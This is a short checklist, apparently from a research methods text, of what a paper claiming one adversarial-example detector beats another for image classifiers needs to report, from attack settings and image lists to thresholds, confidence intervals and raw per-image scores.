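A reader can check a claim that one detector beats another if the paper includes the following:

- **The claim:** whether it concerns these images, new images, retrained detectors or a persistent attacker, and which comparison the researchers chose in advance.
- **The attack:** its library and version, norm, budget, steps, step size, loss function, random start, stopping rule and batch size, with $\kappa$ and the search for $c$ for Carlini-Wagner.
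- **The images:** a list or hashes, and whether the test includes failed attacks and images that the classifier already got wrong.
- **The repetitions:** the number of attack runs, trained copies and restarts, which seeds changed, and how the researchers combined or selected the results.
- **The effort against each detector:** what the attacker knew, how many settings the researchers tried, and how much computation the attack used.
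- **The thresholds:** which images set them, and the FPR on the test images.
- **The difference:** its size, a 95% interval, what that interval covers, the test used, and the total number of comparisons.
- **The raw scores:** both detectors' scores for every image in every run, so that others can repeat the analysis or pair the results with a new detector.
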